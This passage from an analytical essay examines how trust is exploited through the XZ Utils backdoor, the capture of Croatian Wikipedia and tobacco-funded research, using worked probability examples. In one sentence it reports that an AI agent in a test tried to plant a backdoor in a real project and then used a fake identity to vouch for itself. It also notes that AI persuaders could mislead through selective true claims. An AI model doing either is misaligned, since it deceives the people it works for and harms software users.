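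Tan put the backdoor, a hidden way for the attacker to get into a server, in version 5.6.0 on 24 February 2024. Two weeks later, Tan put a revised one in version 5.6.1. Tan then asked developers of the Fedora and Ubuntu versions of Linux to adopt the new releases. An account that had contributed a change the backdoor relied on asked Debian to adopt them too.

### What each defence did

*Federated Trust for Embodied Robot Capability Marketplaces* (2026) points out that Tan's own key would have signed the malicious release. A signature check would therefore have correctly confirmed that the release came from the named maintainer. But the attacker behind that name was still unidentified in July 2026, according to FOSS Force's *The XZ Backdoor Long Con Chronicled in 'Half a Second'* (2026).

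The track record was accurate too. Przymus and Durieux report that only eight of Tan's commits, or recorded changes, contained malicious code, all from 2024. Anyone who examined the record at the end of 2023 would have agreed with Collin that Tan was a reliable contributor. A few of Tan's habits look suspicious now, but Przymus and Durieux say they are often indistinguishable from those of a keen and skilled volunteer. A maintainer who turned away everyone with these habits would lose a lot of honest help.

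Reviewers did not catch the change, although anyone could read the code. Tan hid most of the backdoor in test data that no one expected to be readable. The part that switched it on was only in the downloadable package, so even someone who read every line of the public code would not have seen it. In early March, testing tools at Red Hat, the company behind Fedora, began reporting errors. Tan published a supposed fix, which Cox calls a misdirection, "but an effective one".

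Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the PostgreSQL database, found the backdoor after noticing that remote logins on his test machines were using a lot of processing power and that a tool for finding memory errors was reporting problems. His report to a security mailing list, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (2024), shows a failed login taking about 0.8 seconds with the new version of XZ Utils and 0.3 with the old one.

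Freund first guessed that someone had tampered with Debian's copy of the program, and only later traced the fault to XZ Utils itself. He then judged the source by what he had found. Because the suspicious activity had lasted for weeks, he reasoned that either the person making the changes was involved or an intruder had deeply compromised their computer. He thought an intruder was less likely, since the same person had been writing to several mailing lists about the "fixes".

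He told Debian and other Linux developers privately on 28 March, and Debian went back to an older version of XZ Utils the same day. The bad releases had mostly reached only test versions of Linux, and as far as Przymus and Durieux know, nobody ever used the backdoor. They attribute the discovery partly to luck.

Once people knew that Tan was an attacker, they doubted everything from the project. Liguori (2024), replying to Freund on the list, said he would not trust even the older releases, because the attacker clearly had the signing key and could have altered them. GitHub, the site that hosted the code, suspended Collin's account along with Tan's for several days. Collin then had to search nearly three years of changes for malicious ones. Reading the changes let him keep the good ones, whereas judging by source alone would have meant discarding all of Tan's work.

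### When betrayal pays

The economist Joel Sobel had described the logic of such an attack four decades earlier in *A Theory of Credibility* (1985). He models a person deciding whether to trust an adviser whose motives she can learn only from his actions. An adviser becomes credible by repeatedly giving accurate and valuable information. An enemy also has a reason to do this while the stakes are low, so that he can later do what Sobel calls cashing in on his reputation, by telling one lie that the listener will believe when the stakes are high.

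A simplified example with invented numbers shows when cashing in pays. A listener thinks an adviser is equally likely to be a friend, who never lies, or an enemy. She assumes that an enemy would lie with 20% probability in any given round, and that she would find out straight afterwards. Honest advice is worth 1 unit to her, and a lie costs her whatever she has put at stake. If *b* is the chance that the next piece of advice is a lie, following it pays on average as long as:

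amount at stake < (1 − *b*) ÷ *b*

Each honest round makes it more likely that the adviser is a friend, so she can sensibly risk more.

| Honest rounds so far | Belief that the adviser is a friend | Chance that the next advice is a lie | Most she should risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10% | 9 |
| 5 | 75% | 4.9% | 19 |
| 10 | 90% | 1.9% | 51 |
| 20 | 98.9% | 0.23% | 438 |

Suppose an enemy gains whatever she loses, and each honest round takes the enemy 2 units of work. The enemy gains 9 by lying at once. Waiting 20 rounds takes 40 units of work, but the enemy can then gain up to 438, or 398 after subtracting the work. The longer record increased her trust and raised the possible gain from betraying it nearly fiftyfold.

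An enemy benefits from waiting only if she will eventually risk a lot. If she never has more than 15 to lose, she needs to see four honest rounds before she will risk all of it. An enemy who waited that long would give up 8 to gain 15, for a net gain of 7, which is less than the 9 available by lying at the start. The enemy would therefore lie at once, and she would lose less. Limiting what any one adviser can decide, however good their record, protects her in a way that studying the record more closely can't.

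The figures in the table also depend on her assumption that enemies are impatient. If every enemy waits until the twenty-first round to lie, as a careful attacker would, then friends and enemies both produce 20 honest rounds, and she can't use the record to tell them apart. She should still think there is a 50% chance that the adviser is an enemy, and an enemy is now certain to lie, so she should risk at most 1 rather than 438.

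Sobel's theory also explains why long arrangements can work without a binding contract. Even a selfish adviser stays honest while the future benefits of being trusted outweigh the gain from one betrayal. XZ Utils got two years of useful maintenance from someone who meant to attack it.

The effort that honest work takes also matters. If each round took the enemy 0.2 units of effort instead of 2, waiting four rounds for a prize of 15 would leave a net gain of 14.2, so patience would be worthwhile after all. Przymus and Durieux warn that language models could make believable contributions easy to produce, and suggest crediting automated changes to the tool that made them, so that nobody earns a reputation from them. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) reports that an AI agent in a test tried to plant a backdoor and, when challenged,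 used a fake identity to vouch for itself.

### What open-source projects changed

Most of the changes since 2024 make it harder to hide something in a release. One began before Freund's discovery, when developers of the component that connected the login program to XZ Utils accepted a change on 5 March 2024 that removed the connection. One security researcher has speculated that this hurried the attacker. Przymus and Durieux list other changes made by early 2025. Several projects cut the number of outside programs they rely on. One programmer wrote backseat-signed, a tool that helps check that a Linux package comes from the published source code. XZ Utils gained a second maintainer, a long-standing contributor, and became more active than it was before Tan arrived.

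Tools that judge the contributors themselves have been slower to appear. *Beneath the Mask* (2025) noted that no one had tried to automatically detect behaviour like Tan's in other projects, and looked for signs of it in contribution data. According to *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (2026), participants at a July 2025 summit on government software supply chains said that with open-source software they trust the code and the process that delivered it, but still want to know who was involved.

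*Federated Trust for Embodied Robot Capability Marketplaces* proposes that two of three parties should sign each release, for example the maintainer, someone from a Linux distribution and an outside auditor. This would limit what one trusted person can do, as long as the others actually inspect the release. If the attacker holds one key and each of the other two signers misses the backdoor half the time, there is a 75% chance that at least one of them will approve it. If each misses it only 10% of the time, the chance falls to 19%.

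An attack in spring 2026 was more direct. It targeted Axios, a widely used JavaScript library, and the packages it infected normally get more than 100 million downloads a week. Help Net Security's *Social engineering attacks on open source developers are escalating* (2026) describes how North Korean hackers spent weeks deceiving the library's real maintainer with a fake company workspace and a fake video call, until he installed malicious software that he thought was an update. They then used his access to publish harmful versions. The same campaign targeted many other maintainers.

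The Axios maintainer had earned his reputation honestly, so even a perfect test of his character would not have helped. Stronger login checks would not have helped much either. Хакер's *Axios был взломан с помощью социальной инженерии* (2026) quotes the head of the security company Socket saying that two-factor authentication is useless once an attacker controls the maintainer's computer. After the attack, the maintainer changed his credentials and set up releases that nobody can alter after publication. Jia Tan had worked for more than a year to gain comparable access to XZ Utils.

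### From code to arguments

Freund could tell that something was wrong by measuring how long a login took, without understanding the backdoor or suspecting Tan. Anyone who doubted him could repeat the measurement. But the backdoor stayed inactive in some settings where an investigator might look for it, so his method worked only because he ran the program under nearly normal conditions.

Participants in a long reflection can test parts of an argument in similar ways. They can compare a prediction with what happened, recompute a statistic, or check a formal proof by machine. They can also apply a moral principle to cases its author didn't mention and see whether it leads somewhere unacceptable, which is a little like running a program on new inputs. But that test relies on their own moral judgment, which an adviser they have trusted for years may have helped to form, whereas Jia Tan could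 not influence the clock Freund used.

Software can also be tried out and withdrawn. Debian could return to an older version within hours, and few people had the new one because it was released in stages. Participants could likewise adopt moral conclusions provisionally and on a small scale. That would expose a conclusion with bad practical effects, but a false one might cause no visible trouble, or none until after an irreversible decision.

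The limit on what any one adviser can decide carries over better, because it doesn't depend on a test. Participants could refuse to let any person or AI system settle an irreversible question alone, even after centuries of good advice. The rule assumes that the others who must agree are independent, so an attacker who brings enough allies into the group will get past it.

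## The takeover of Croatian Wikipedia

On the Croatian-language edition of Wikipedia, the online encyclopedia that anyone can edit, allies brought in one after another took over a group that was supposed to make decisions together. Jia Tan, who was one patient person or posed as one, needed the trust of a single maintainer, whereas the Croatian administrators captured an institution with elections, rules and millions of readers and controlled it for about a decade.

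### Wikipedia's rules on sources

Most Wikipedia editors are volunteers who use pseudonyms, so an editor can seldom win an argument by having a doctorate. Instead, the verifiability policy requires a citation to a reliable published source for any claim that someone might challenge. The policy against original research bars editors from adding their own findings or combining two sources to reach a conclusion that appears in neither. A historian who finds a letter in an archive has to publish it elsewhere before an editor can cite it. When editors disagree, they are supposed to discuss which sources support each view and how good those sources are.

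This is mainly a source-based defence. Editors do read the source to see whether it supports the claim, but they don't try to settle the question themselves.

Editors of English Wikipedia keep a public list of sources they have repeatedly argued about. They discuss a newspaper or website, usually by looking at its fact-checking, corrections and past errors, and another editor sums up the outcome as a rating.

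| Rating | What it means for editors |
|---|---|
| Generally reliable | They can normally cite it on subjects it knows well |
| No consensus | They decide case by case |
| Generally unreliable | They should normally look for something better |
| Deprecated | They should almost never cite it, and the software warns those who try |
| Blacklisted | The software blocks links to it |

In 2017, for example, editors decided that the *Daily Mail*, a British newspaper, was generally unreliable. They can change a rating if a source gets better or worse, so the list works as a track record that many people maintain together.

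Other institutions rely on Wikipedia. *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (Kharazian, Starbird and Hill, 2023) notes that YouTube links videos claiming that the earth is flat to the English Wikipedia article on the subject. But each of the more than 300 language editions writes and enforces its own policies and chooses its own administrators, and few people have authority across all of them. A reader who trusts Wikipedia because of its English edition may not realise that different people run the edition she is reading.

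### How the administrators held power

An administrator can delete pages and block other editors. A "bureaucrat" can appoint administrators, and a "checkuser" can see technical data, such as internet addresses, that may show whether one person is running several accounts. Someone who controls all three roles can decide who becomes an administrator, who is blocked and how cheating is investigated.

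Kharazian and colleagues interviewed 15 people in 2022, including editors of the Croatian and Serbian editions and volunteers who work across many editions. The interviewees said that the founders of the Croatian edition became much less active between 2005 and 2007, and that a second generation of administrators replaced them. For a time, one of the new administrators was practically the only active bureaucrat. Another gathered a devoted following, moved decisions to private chat groups, and installed friendly administrators and two checkusers. One of the checkusers later fabricated data to help him.

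In June 2021, the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that hosts Wikipedia, published an outside expert's assessment, which concluded that the group had held de facto control of the Croatian edition from at least 2011 to 2020. According to The Record's *Wikimedia bans admin of Wikipedia Croatia for pushing radical right agendas*, the assessment describes the members as apparently "real-life friends, ideological sympathisers, and political allies". An administrator with the username Kubura also ran about eighty fake accounts. The edition averaged 181 active editors a month from 2016. The fake accounts took part in discussions and elections, so the group could appear to have more support than it had.

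Croatian Wikipedia had no written procedure for removing an administrator and no adopted policy on when to block someone. One editor told Kharazian and colleagues that an administrator had blocked a person for pointing out far-right bias and justified the block with a rule against hate speech. Administrators kept deleting another editor's work on LGBT subjects over points of language or style.

Blocking critics also changes the outcome of later discussions. Suppose 12 of 20 editors think a far-right website is an unreliable source, and the other eight think it is reliable. If administrators have already blocked eight of the 12, the remaining editors favour the website by eight to four. Six fake accounts supporting it would make it 14 to four. Anyone who reads the discussion afterwards will see a large majority reached by the usual procedure.

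### What the group did to the articles

The clearest example is the article on Jasenovac, a concentration camp run by the Ustaša, the fascist movement that governed Croatia as a Nazi puppet state during the Second World War. The English, German, French and Spanish editions called it a concentration and extermination camp. From 2017 to 2020, the Croatian edition called it a "collection and labor camp". Its editors gave historians' estimates of the number of victims the same weight as the much lower figures of known deniers.

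The Record lists other distortions the assessment found. One article claimed that Hitler attacked Poland after Poles had committed genocide against Germans. Others used far-right news sites to disparage left-wing and liberal activists. Al Jazeera's *Are Croat nationalists pushing a political agenda on Wikipedia?* adds that articles portrayed convicted war criminals positively and sometimes left out the charges. One editor cited his own work for a far-right website as a reliable source.

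Articles like these still had footnotes. The group could satisfy the rule that claims need published sources because it also decided which publications were good enough.

### Who raised the alarm

The takeover was never much of a secret. Editors began complaining in about 2007 and news stories appeared from 2010, according to Smallbones (2021), in *Croatian Wikipedia*, an article for Wikipedia's volunteer newspaper. In September 2013, a Facebook page began collecting the worst articles, a national newspaper put the story on its front page, and Croatia's education minister told students to use other sources. The Daily Dot (2013) described a small group of administrators who had gradually taken over. Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's co-founder, said that such complaints were nothing new. Five years later, Milekić (2018), in *Croatian-language Wikipedia*, reported that the edition defined Jasenovac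 as a labour camp.

Critics found the bias by comparing the Croatian articles with those in other languages and with the work of historians. They needed both comparisons, because differences between language editions show that some accounts are incomplete or wrong, but not which ones. Kharazian and colleagues cite a study by Rogers of articles on the 1995 Srebrenica massacre, in which the English, Dutch, Serbian, Croatian and Serbo-Croatian editions each told the story differently. On Jasenovac, historians outside Wikipedia could show which accounts were incomplete or wrong, because the group had no control over what those historians published.

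Random checks would have been much less useful. In 2011, Kubelka and Šoštarić had 24 experts compare 250 randomly chosen Croatian Wikipedia articles with their counterparts in the national encyclopedia. The experts judged 91% of the Wikipedia articles neutral and only 2% not neutral. The group's control was then at an early stage, so the study doesn't measure how bad the edition became. But even at the worst point, a random sample of 250 could have missed the problem. The assessment found profound distortion in hundreds of articles. If 500 of the edition's 213,000 articles were distorted this way, the sample would have had only a 44% chance of including even one. Critics did better by checking the subjects that a Croatian nationalist would most want to change.

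### Why insiders could not fix it

An editor who objected had to appeal to the people she was complaining about, and they could block her if she persisted. Many others left because the atmosphere was hostile. Increasingly, the editors who remained agreed with the group or avoided its subjects.

Editors could also open a public discussion on a site shared by all the editions, and did so several times. The assessment concluded that this system had evidently failed. The Foundation usually stays out of content disputes to protect editors' independence. Jan Eissfeldt, its head of trust and safety, told Smallbones that the Foundation "did not adequately understand some of the unique risks" involved.

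The recovery began in 2020, when evidence emerged that Kubura was manipulating discussions and elections with fake accounts. In November, after a discussion open to editors from every edition, he became the first of the group to lose access to all of Wikimedia's projects. The Record credits the Foundation with this ban, but Smallbones attributes it to the editors' discussion. By the following spring, the Croatian community had removed other members of the group from their posts, and new administrators began rewriting the articles. Proof of the fake accounts had achieved much more than thirteen years of complaints about content. That makes some sense, because outsiders who don't read Croatian or know the history can still understand that one person shouldn't vote many times.

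The assessment's author stayed anonymous, presumably to avoid harassment, so readers had only the Foundation's word that he was a native speaker with decades of experience studying disinformation. But they could compare the findings and case studies, which make up about a third of the document, with the articles.

Outsiders can't always tell so easily who is in the wrong. In March 2021, a group of Bosnian academics began adding material to the Bosnian edition. By May, administrators had banned three of their five accounts. The academics told Al Jazeera that the administrators were spreading nationalist propaganda, and the Foundation said it would pass their concerns to the Bosnian edition's own volunteers. If the academics were right, this sent their complaint to the people it was about. But five people who arrive together to change how an encyclopedia describes nationality can look like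 a coordinated campaign, and honest administrators might have banned them too.

### Why the Serbian edition escaped

The assessment partly blamed the 2003 decision to have separate Croatian, Serbian and Bosnian editions, which sorted editors by national viewpoint even though speakers of these languages understand one another. Kharazian and colleagues reply that the same split created the Serbian edition, which was about as attractive a target and has had nationalist bias but no comparable takeover.

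They point to two differences in how the editions governed themselves. The Serbian edition at first made anyone who edited for a month an administrator and anyone who stayed for two months a bureaucrat. It also adopted detailed rules for electing and removing administrators, and required voters to have accounts at least three months old. One editor described the community as split about evenly between liberals and right-wingers, so neither side could take over quietly.

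Jia Tan would easily have passed a one-month test. If this explanation is right, the Serbian approach worked because so many people held power that one more attacker gained little. The evidence is fairly thin because it comes from 15 interviews and a comparison of two editions, and some of the interviewees had been in conflict with the group they described. Serbian also has more speakers than Croatian (about 7.3 million against 4.9 million).

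The assessment recommended choosing administrators jointly across the related editions and considering a full merger. A merged edition would have a more varied community and be harder to capture. But readers would have fewer separately run editions to compare, and a group that did take over the merged edition would control the encyclopedia for all the countries at once.

### Capturing the people who rate the sources

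The Croatian administrators captured the editors who rate sources, which let them approve friendly newspapers and reject honest ones without having to change the newspapers themselves. If they had captured a newspaper instead, Wikipedia's editors could have noticed its errors, lowered its rating and cited others.

Citing more sources protects readers against errors in individual sources, but not against captors who control the source ratings. Suppose an article includes a disputed claim only if most of the approved sources it cites support it. Suppose also that each source has an independent 5% chance of wrongly supporting the claim, and that there is a 1% chance that captors control the ratings, in which case they approve whichever sources they need.

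| Approved sources cited | Chance of a false claim, honest ratings | Chance of a false claim, 1% chance of captured ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 6% |
| 3 | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| 11 | 0.0006% | 1.0% |

If the ratings are honest, citing more sources reduces the risk almost to zero, but if someone may have taken control of the ratings, the risk never falls below 1%, however many sources the article cites. The same limit applies to C2PA's list of recognised signers and to the trusted sources behind Forethought's reliability scores. Participants in a long reflection could use several bodies that rate sources separately, but they would then need a way to decide which to believe.

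### Capture over time

A small yearly risk of capture adds up over a long period, just as a small chance of fooling a judge adds up over many drafts. If an institution has an independent 1% chance of capture each year, its chance of capture over 50 years is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 40%. The risk also adds up across institutions. If twenty institutions each have that same independent risk, the chance that captors take at least one in a single year is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%.

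| Years | One particular institution | At least one of twenty | More than half of twenty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 18% | Practically zero |
| 10 | 10% | 87% | Less than one in a million |
| 50 | 40% | Over 99.9% | 12% |
| 100 | 63% | Over 99.9% | 84% |

It therefore becomes unsafe within a decade to trust a claim as soon as any one of twenty institutions asserts it. Waiting for a majority is safe for much longer, but not for the centuries that Ord has in mind.

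The 1% is only an illustration. More than 300 editions over roughly 20 years make about 6,000 edition-years. One capture is well documented, and there are reports of similar trouble in the Azerbaijani, Japanese, Chechen and Hindi editions. Counting all five as captures gives a rate of about 0.08% a year. But many editions are too small to be worth capturing, and some captures may have gone unnoticed. If we count only the Croatian edition before 2011 and the Serbian one up to 2022, there was one capture in about 27 edition-years, or nearly 4% a year. That rate is probably too high, because researchers chose this pair after one of them had been captured.

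The table also assumes that nobody ever recovers a captured institution. At 1% a year, an institution stays free for 100 years on average. If each capture lasts ten years, as on Croatian Wikipedia, the institution spends about 9% of its time captured (10 ÷ 110), and the chance that more than half of the twenty institutions are captured at once stays below one in a million. If captures last 50 years, each institution spends a third of its time captured, and that chance is about 4%. So over several centuries, it may be more useful to find and reverse captures quickly than to make each one slightly less likely. Recovery needs someone the captors don't control, such as the editors from other editions who banned Kubura.

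All of this assumes that the capture of one institution doesn't make the capture of another more likely. This is false if the institutions share staff, funders or a body that appoints their leaders, or if one political movement wants to control them all. The Croatian, Serbian and Bosnian editions shared some volunteers, and nationalists had reasons to target each of them.

Suppose that the twenty institutions always fall together, with a 1% chance each year. The chance that at least one falls in a given year is then 1%, compared with 18% if they fell independently, so scandals are rarer. But the chance that all twenty fall within 50 years is about 40%, compared with about one in 100 million if they were independent. A participant who sees twenty institutions agree, with no scandal for decades, can't tell whether they are independent and honest or would all fall to the same captor.

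## Tobacco research: sound studies, selectively funded and publicised

A sponsor can mislead the public about a whole field of research without taking over any institution in it. American tobacco companies did this from the 1950s, and many of the studies they used were honest.

In December 1952, *Reader's Digest*, then the world's most widely circulated magazine, published "Cancer by the Carton". Six months later, doctors in New York finished an experiment in which mice painted with cigarette tar developed cancers. Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018) describe the industry's response in *How to Beat Science and Influence People*. They rely mostly on *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), for which the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway used company documents that came out in lawsuits in the 1990s. In December 1953, the heads of six companies met with the public relations firm Hill and Knowlton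 and agreed to counter the science with more science. According to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, John W. Hill, who ran the firm, convinced them that supporting research would serve them better than shunning it.

In 1954 the tobacco companies set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee and hired a prominent geneticist, C. C. Little, to run it. The committee announced itself in "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", an advertisement that ran in more than 300 daily newspapers, according to CSTS's *Universities and Tobacco*. It also sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers a pamphlet that emphasised favourable research and questioned the rest.

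The committee also paid for research on other causes of disease. It supported Wilhelm Hueper of the National Cancer Institute, who had shown convincingly that asbestos causes lung cancer. The industry could use his sound work to make the role of cigarettes look less certain. *Industrial Distraction* (O'Connor and Freeborn, 2025) adds that the industry promoted research on air pollution, coal smoke and even early marriage as causes of lung disease.

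The tobacco companies lied, but the scientists who did the studies didn't have to. Kessler (2006), the federal judge in *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc*, found that the companies had falsely denied the link between smoking and disease although they recognised it in their internal documents. The US Department of Justice (2003) had told the court that the industry's lawyers recommended which of its special research projects to approve.

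The tobacco industry did not mislead most experts for long. In 1957 a study group that included members of the American Cancer Society and the National Cancer Institute concluded that smoking was a cause of lung cancer "beyond a reasonable doubt", according to *Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer*. But the industry did keep the public and policymakers lagging behind the scientists.

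### How true results can produce a false belief

Historians can't rerun the 1950s without the committee, so they can't easily tell how much of the delay it caused. Smoking was popular, including among doctors and legislators, and the companies gave money to politicians. Weatherall and colleagues therefore built a computer model to see what selective sharing could do by itself. It works like this:

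1. There are two treatments. A works half the time. B works slightly more often, say 55% of the time, but nobody knows whether its true rate is 55% or 45%.
2. Each scientist starts with a random degree of belief that B is better. Those who favour B test it on a fixed number of patients. The others use A, which teaches them nothing new.
3. Scientists share all their results with their colleagues, and everyone updates by Bayes' rule.
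4. Policymakers start out sceptical of B. They hear from some of the scientists and update in the same way.
5. A propagandist sees every result and passes on to the policymakers only those in which B did worse than A.

In the model, believing in A represents believing that cigarettes are safe. In many runs, the scientists became more than 99% sure of the truth while the policymakers became nearly certain of A, although every result anyone saw was real.

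The arithmetic shows why. With these success rates, a study changes the odds that B is better as follows:

odds after the study = odds before × (0.55 ÷ 0.45)^(successes − failures)

Suppose that twenty scientists each test B on ten patients in every round. On average, each study has one more success than failure, so a policymaker who hears from ten scientists gets a net 10 successes. But about 26% of studies this small have more failures than successes, by three on average. The propagandist has about five such studies to pass on in each round, with a net 16 failures. Overall, the policymaker receives a net 6 failures, and her odds typically fall to about a third. If she hears from all twenty scientists as well as the propagandist, she receives a net 4 successes and her odds roughly double.

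The model by Weatherall and colleagues counts some studies twice, because a policymaker can get the same result from a scientist and from the propagandist. They did this deliberately, since repetition makes evidence more influential. When they removed the double counting, the propagandist had less influence, especially over policymakers who heard from many scientists.

Small studies help the propagandist most. The table shows three ways to test B on 10,000 patients.

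| Patients in each study | Number of studies | Chance that a study has more failures than successes | Misleading studies to expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 26% | 262 |
| 100 | 100 | 13% | 13 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.07% | Almost certainly none |

The same applies if the propagandist pays for the research and publishes only the favourable results. Weatherall and colleagues call this biased production. Someone who can afford 1,000 patients could run 1,000 studies of one patient each and publish only the 450 or so in which B failed, making it look as if B never worked.

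If policymakers listen to a fixed number of scientists, a larger field is often easier to misrepresent, because it produces more misleading results for the propagandist to pass on. When the field is large and the question is hard, sharing other people's studies can therefore work better than producing one's own, and it is cheaper and harder to detect.

Slow debate among scientists can also help the propagandist. Earlier work with this kind of model found that scientists who take longer to agree are less likely to settle on the wrong answer. But when the propagandist has more influence on policymakers than the scientists do, each extra round of debate moves policymakers further from the truth. A long reflection is slow by design, so its participants would benefit from the extra time only if they saw a fair sample of the evidence.

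Weatherall and colleagues found a milder version of the same effect when they replaced the propagandist with a well-meaning journalist who reported one result for each side in every round. The Fairness Doctrine imposed a similar rule on American broadcasters from 1949 to 1987, and the tobacco industry used it to demand airtime for favourable research. In the model, policymakers still moved towards the truth, but often much more slowly than when the journalist picked two results at random, and never faster.

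The model can't prove that selective sharing delayed action on smoking. Its policymakers also naively treat the evidence the propagandist sends as an ordinary sample. A reader who knows that someone selected the evidence can judge it better.

### Four studies out of twenty

Suppose smoking causes a certain disease, and twenty honest teams each look for the link. Each team has an 80% chance of finding it. If there were no link, each would have a 5% chance of finding one by accident. Sixteen teams find the link and four miss it by chance. A company sends a reader those four studies and doesn't mention the others.

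A single study that finds nothing has a likelihood ratio of 0.2 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.21. If the reader starts at 50%, her conclusion from the four studies should depend on what she knows about the other studies.

| What the reader knows | Likelihood ratio | Belief in the link, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| She thinks these four are the only studies | 0.002 | 0.2% |
| The company chose them from twenty, and may have had more like them | 0.59 | 37% |
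| The company chose them from a hundred, and may have had more like them | 1 | 50% |
| She has the results of all twenty | About 36 quadrillion | Practically 100% |

A source-based defence doesn't help her much if she applies it to the authors. Each of them has a good track record, each study really comes from the team it names, and nobody has captured any of them. A content-based defence fails too, because the samples are fair, the arithmetic is right, and each team accurately reports finding no link.

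Checking each study more carefully makes her more confident in the false conclusion that there is no link. Suppose she starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that each study is worthless and would have reported no link whatever the truth. The four studies then lower her belief in a link only to 13%. After she investigates the authors and the methods and finds nothing wrong, her belief falls to 0.2%.

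She can find the error only by asking how these four studies reached her. She should look into the track record and interests of whoever chose them. If she learns that twenty teams studied the question, and that the company sent her every study that found no link, she can work out, without reading the other sixteen, that they all found one. An opponent in a debate could also show her the missing sixteen. The AI persuaders that win by making many claims could mislead people in the same way as the company, because a long list of true statements can still be selective.

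### Accurate research on other causes

Research on asbestos misleads in a different way, because it doesn't dispute that smoking is harmful. O'Connor and Freeborn explain it with an example about obesity. A reader gives a 60% probability to the claim that sugary drinks lead to obesity and 40% to the claim that inactivity does. When she learns that obesity has risen, these probabilities should rise to 77% and 52%. If she then becomes certain that inactivity leads to obesity, her probability for drinks should fall to 63%, because inactivity helps explain the rise. Philosophers call this "explaining away".

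O'Connor and Freeborn argue that accurate research on inactivity can worsen her view even though her reasoning is correct, because the sponsor chooses which cause she hears about. Coca-Cola, for example, has funded and publicised research on exercise, so people hear too much about inactivity and too little about sugar. Their argument seems right as long as the evidence about sugar is hard to find. A reader who had the full evidence on both causes would lose nothing by learning more about one of them.

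### How funding can change a field

Tobacco companies mostly failed to change what scientists believed. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) describes a case in which drug companies succeeded without corrupting anyone.

Irregular heartbeats often come before heart attacks, so in the 1970s some cardiologists thought drugs to suppress them would save lives. Bernard Lown of Harvard, who proposed the idea, warned that the drugs could make some patients worse. His group tested the drugs by counting deaths, which took years. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle were more enthusiastic. They measured whether the drugs made heartbeats more regular, which took days or weeks.

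Drug companies funded Morganroth and Winkle and arranged for Morganroth to chair a conference on how regulators should evaluate the drugs. When Winkle found signs of deadly side effects and began testing more rigorously, the companies cancelled his contracts. Researchers who kept using the quicker method published a lot, wrote textbooks and sat on government advisory panels. By the mid-1980s, even researchers without industry money were using that method. In 1989 a large trial that counted deaths showed that the drugs greatly increased the risk of dying. By one estimate, the drugs had killed tens of thousands of people, perhaps hundreds of thousands.

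Morganroth held the same views before the companies funded him. Holman and Bruner call this industrial selection, because the companies chose people who already used a favourable method and then made them more productive.

They modelled it with twenty researchers who update their beliefs rationally and whose money never affects their judgment. Researchers' methods differ, so the same drug looks better under some than under others. Now and then one researcher leaves, and the newcomer learns a method from someone already in the field, with this probability:

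chance of learning researcher *k*'s method = *k*'s experiments ÷ everyone's experiments

In one model, a company pays for extra experiments by any researcher whose method makes its drug look good enough. The more it pays, the less often the field settles on the right answer. If all the researchers use the same method, the company cannot favour some over others.

In an invented example, twenty researchers each run 75 experiments a year, and five of them use a method that makes the drug look better. Those five produce 25% of the data and train 25% of newcomers. If the company pays each of them for 100 more experiments, their share rises to 44%. If a public agency then rewards merit by funding another 100 experiments for anyone who already runs more than 100, only the same five qualify, and their share reaches 55%.

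Holman and Bruner found the same problem in their simulations. An independent agency that funded researchers on merit made the field less accurate, because its money went disproportionately to people whom industry had already made productive. The agency's money made the field more accurate when it ignored industry-funded work in judging merit.

During the long reflection, a wealthy group could bias moral philosophy in the same way, by funding sincere philosophers whose methods already lead to the conclusions it wants. A participant who asked whether money had changed any philosopher's mind would correctly find that it hadn't, even though the field as a whole had become a captured source.

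### Registering studies in advance

The main remedy for hidden results is to make researchers record each trial in a public register before it starts. In the example of the twenty studies, a reader could check the register, see twenty entries and ask about the other sixteen. The United States has such a register, ClinicalTrials.gov, where researchers have been able to post results since 2007.

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, looked at 55 large, publicly funded trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 showed a significant benefit, compared with only 2 of the 25 published later. This would be expected if trial registration stopped researchers from picking their most favourable measurement after seeing the data. But other things also changed around 2000, and better standard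 care could have made new drugs look less useful.

By contrast, *Association of trial registration with the results and conclusions of published trials* reports that registered trials of new cancer drugs were as likely to favour the drug as unregistered ones, even after allowing for trial size and industry sponsorship. This may be because companies registered their most promising trials first.

Many researchers also don't comply fully. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* covers trials that finished between 2014 and 2017. Researchers registered 64% of them in advance and, more than five years later, had posted summary results on the register for only 46%. When so many honest researchers leave results out, a missing result is weak evidence that someone is hiding it, just as a missing credential is weak evidence against a photograph when few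 honest photographers use credentials.

Registration also deals with only one of the industry's methods.

| What the sponsor does | What the reader doesn't see | Whether registration reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Publishes only the favourable studies it paid for | Its other studies | Yes, if it registers them all |
| Publicises favourable studies by other people | Published studies it left out | Partly, but a full review of the literature is better |
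| Pays for research on other causes | How much less research there is on its own product | No |
| Funds researchers whose methods suit it | Studies that nobody had the money to run | No |

A sponsor can also register a study honestly after trying out designs in private. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, warn that social media companies can do this because they own the data and can test as many designs as they like. They also note that Meta's researchers used a lenient threshold (*p* < 0.1) in a study of its platform's benefits for wellbeing, while research on its possible harm to the 2020 US election used stricter corrections. One election result had a *p*-value of 0.015 before correction and 0.076 after it. The researchers called it not significant, although even the corrected value would have passed the threshold used in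 the wellbeing study.

Weatherall and colleagues suggest rewarding scientists for running a few large studies, including those that find nothing, and having small teams pool their data before they publish. Both changes would leave a propagandist with fewer misleading results to share. Weatherall and colleagues also suggest that policymakers consult as many scientists as possible, and perhaps discount evidence that someone may have filtered. But some sensible-looking ways of discounting unreliable sources can leave a community permanently divided.

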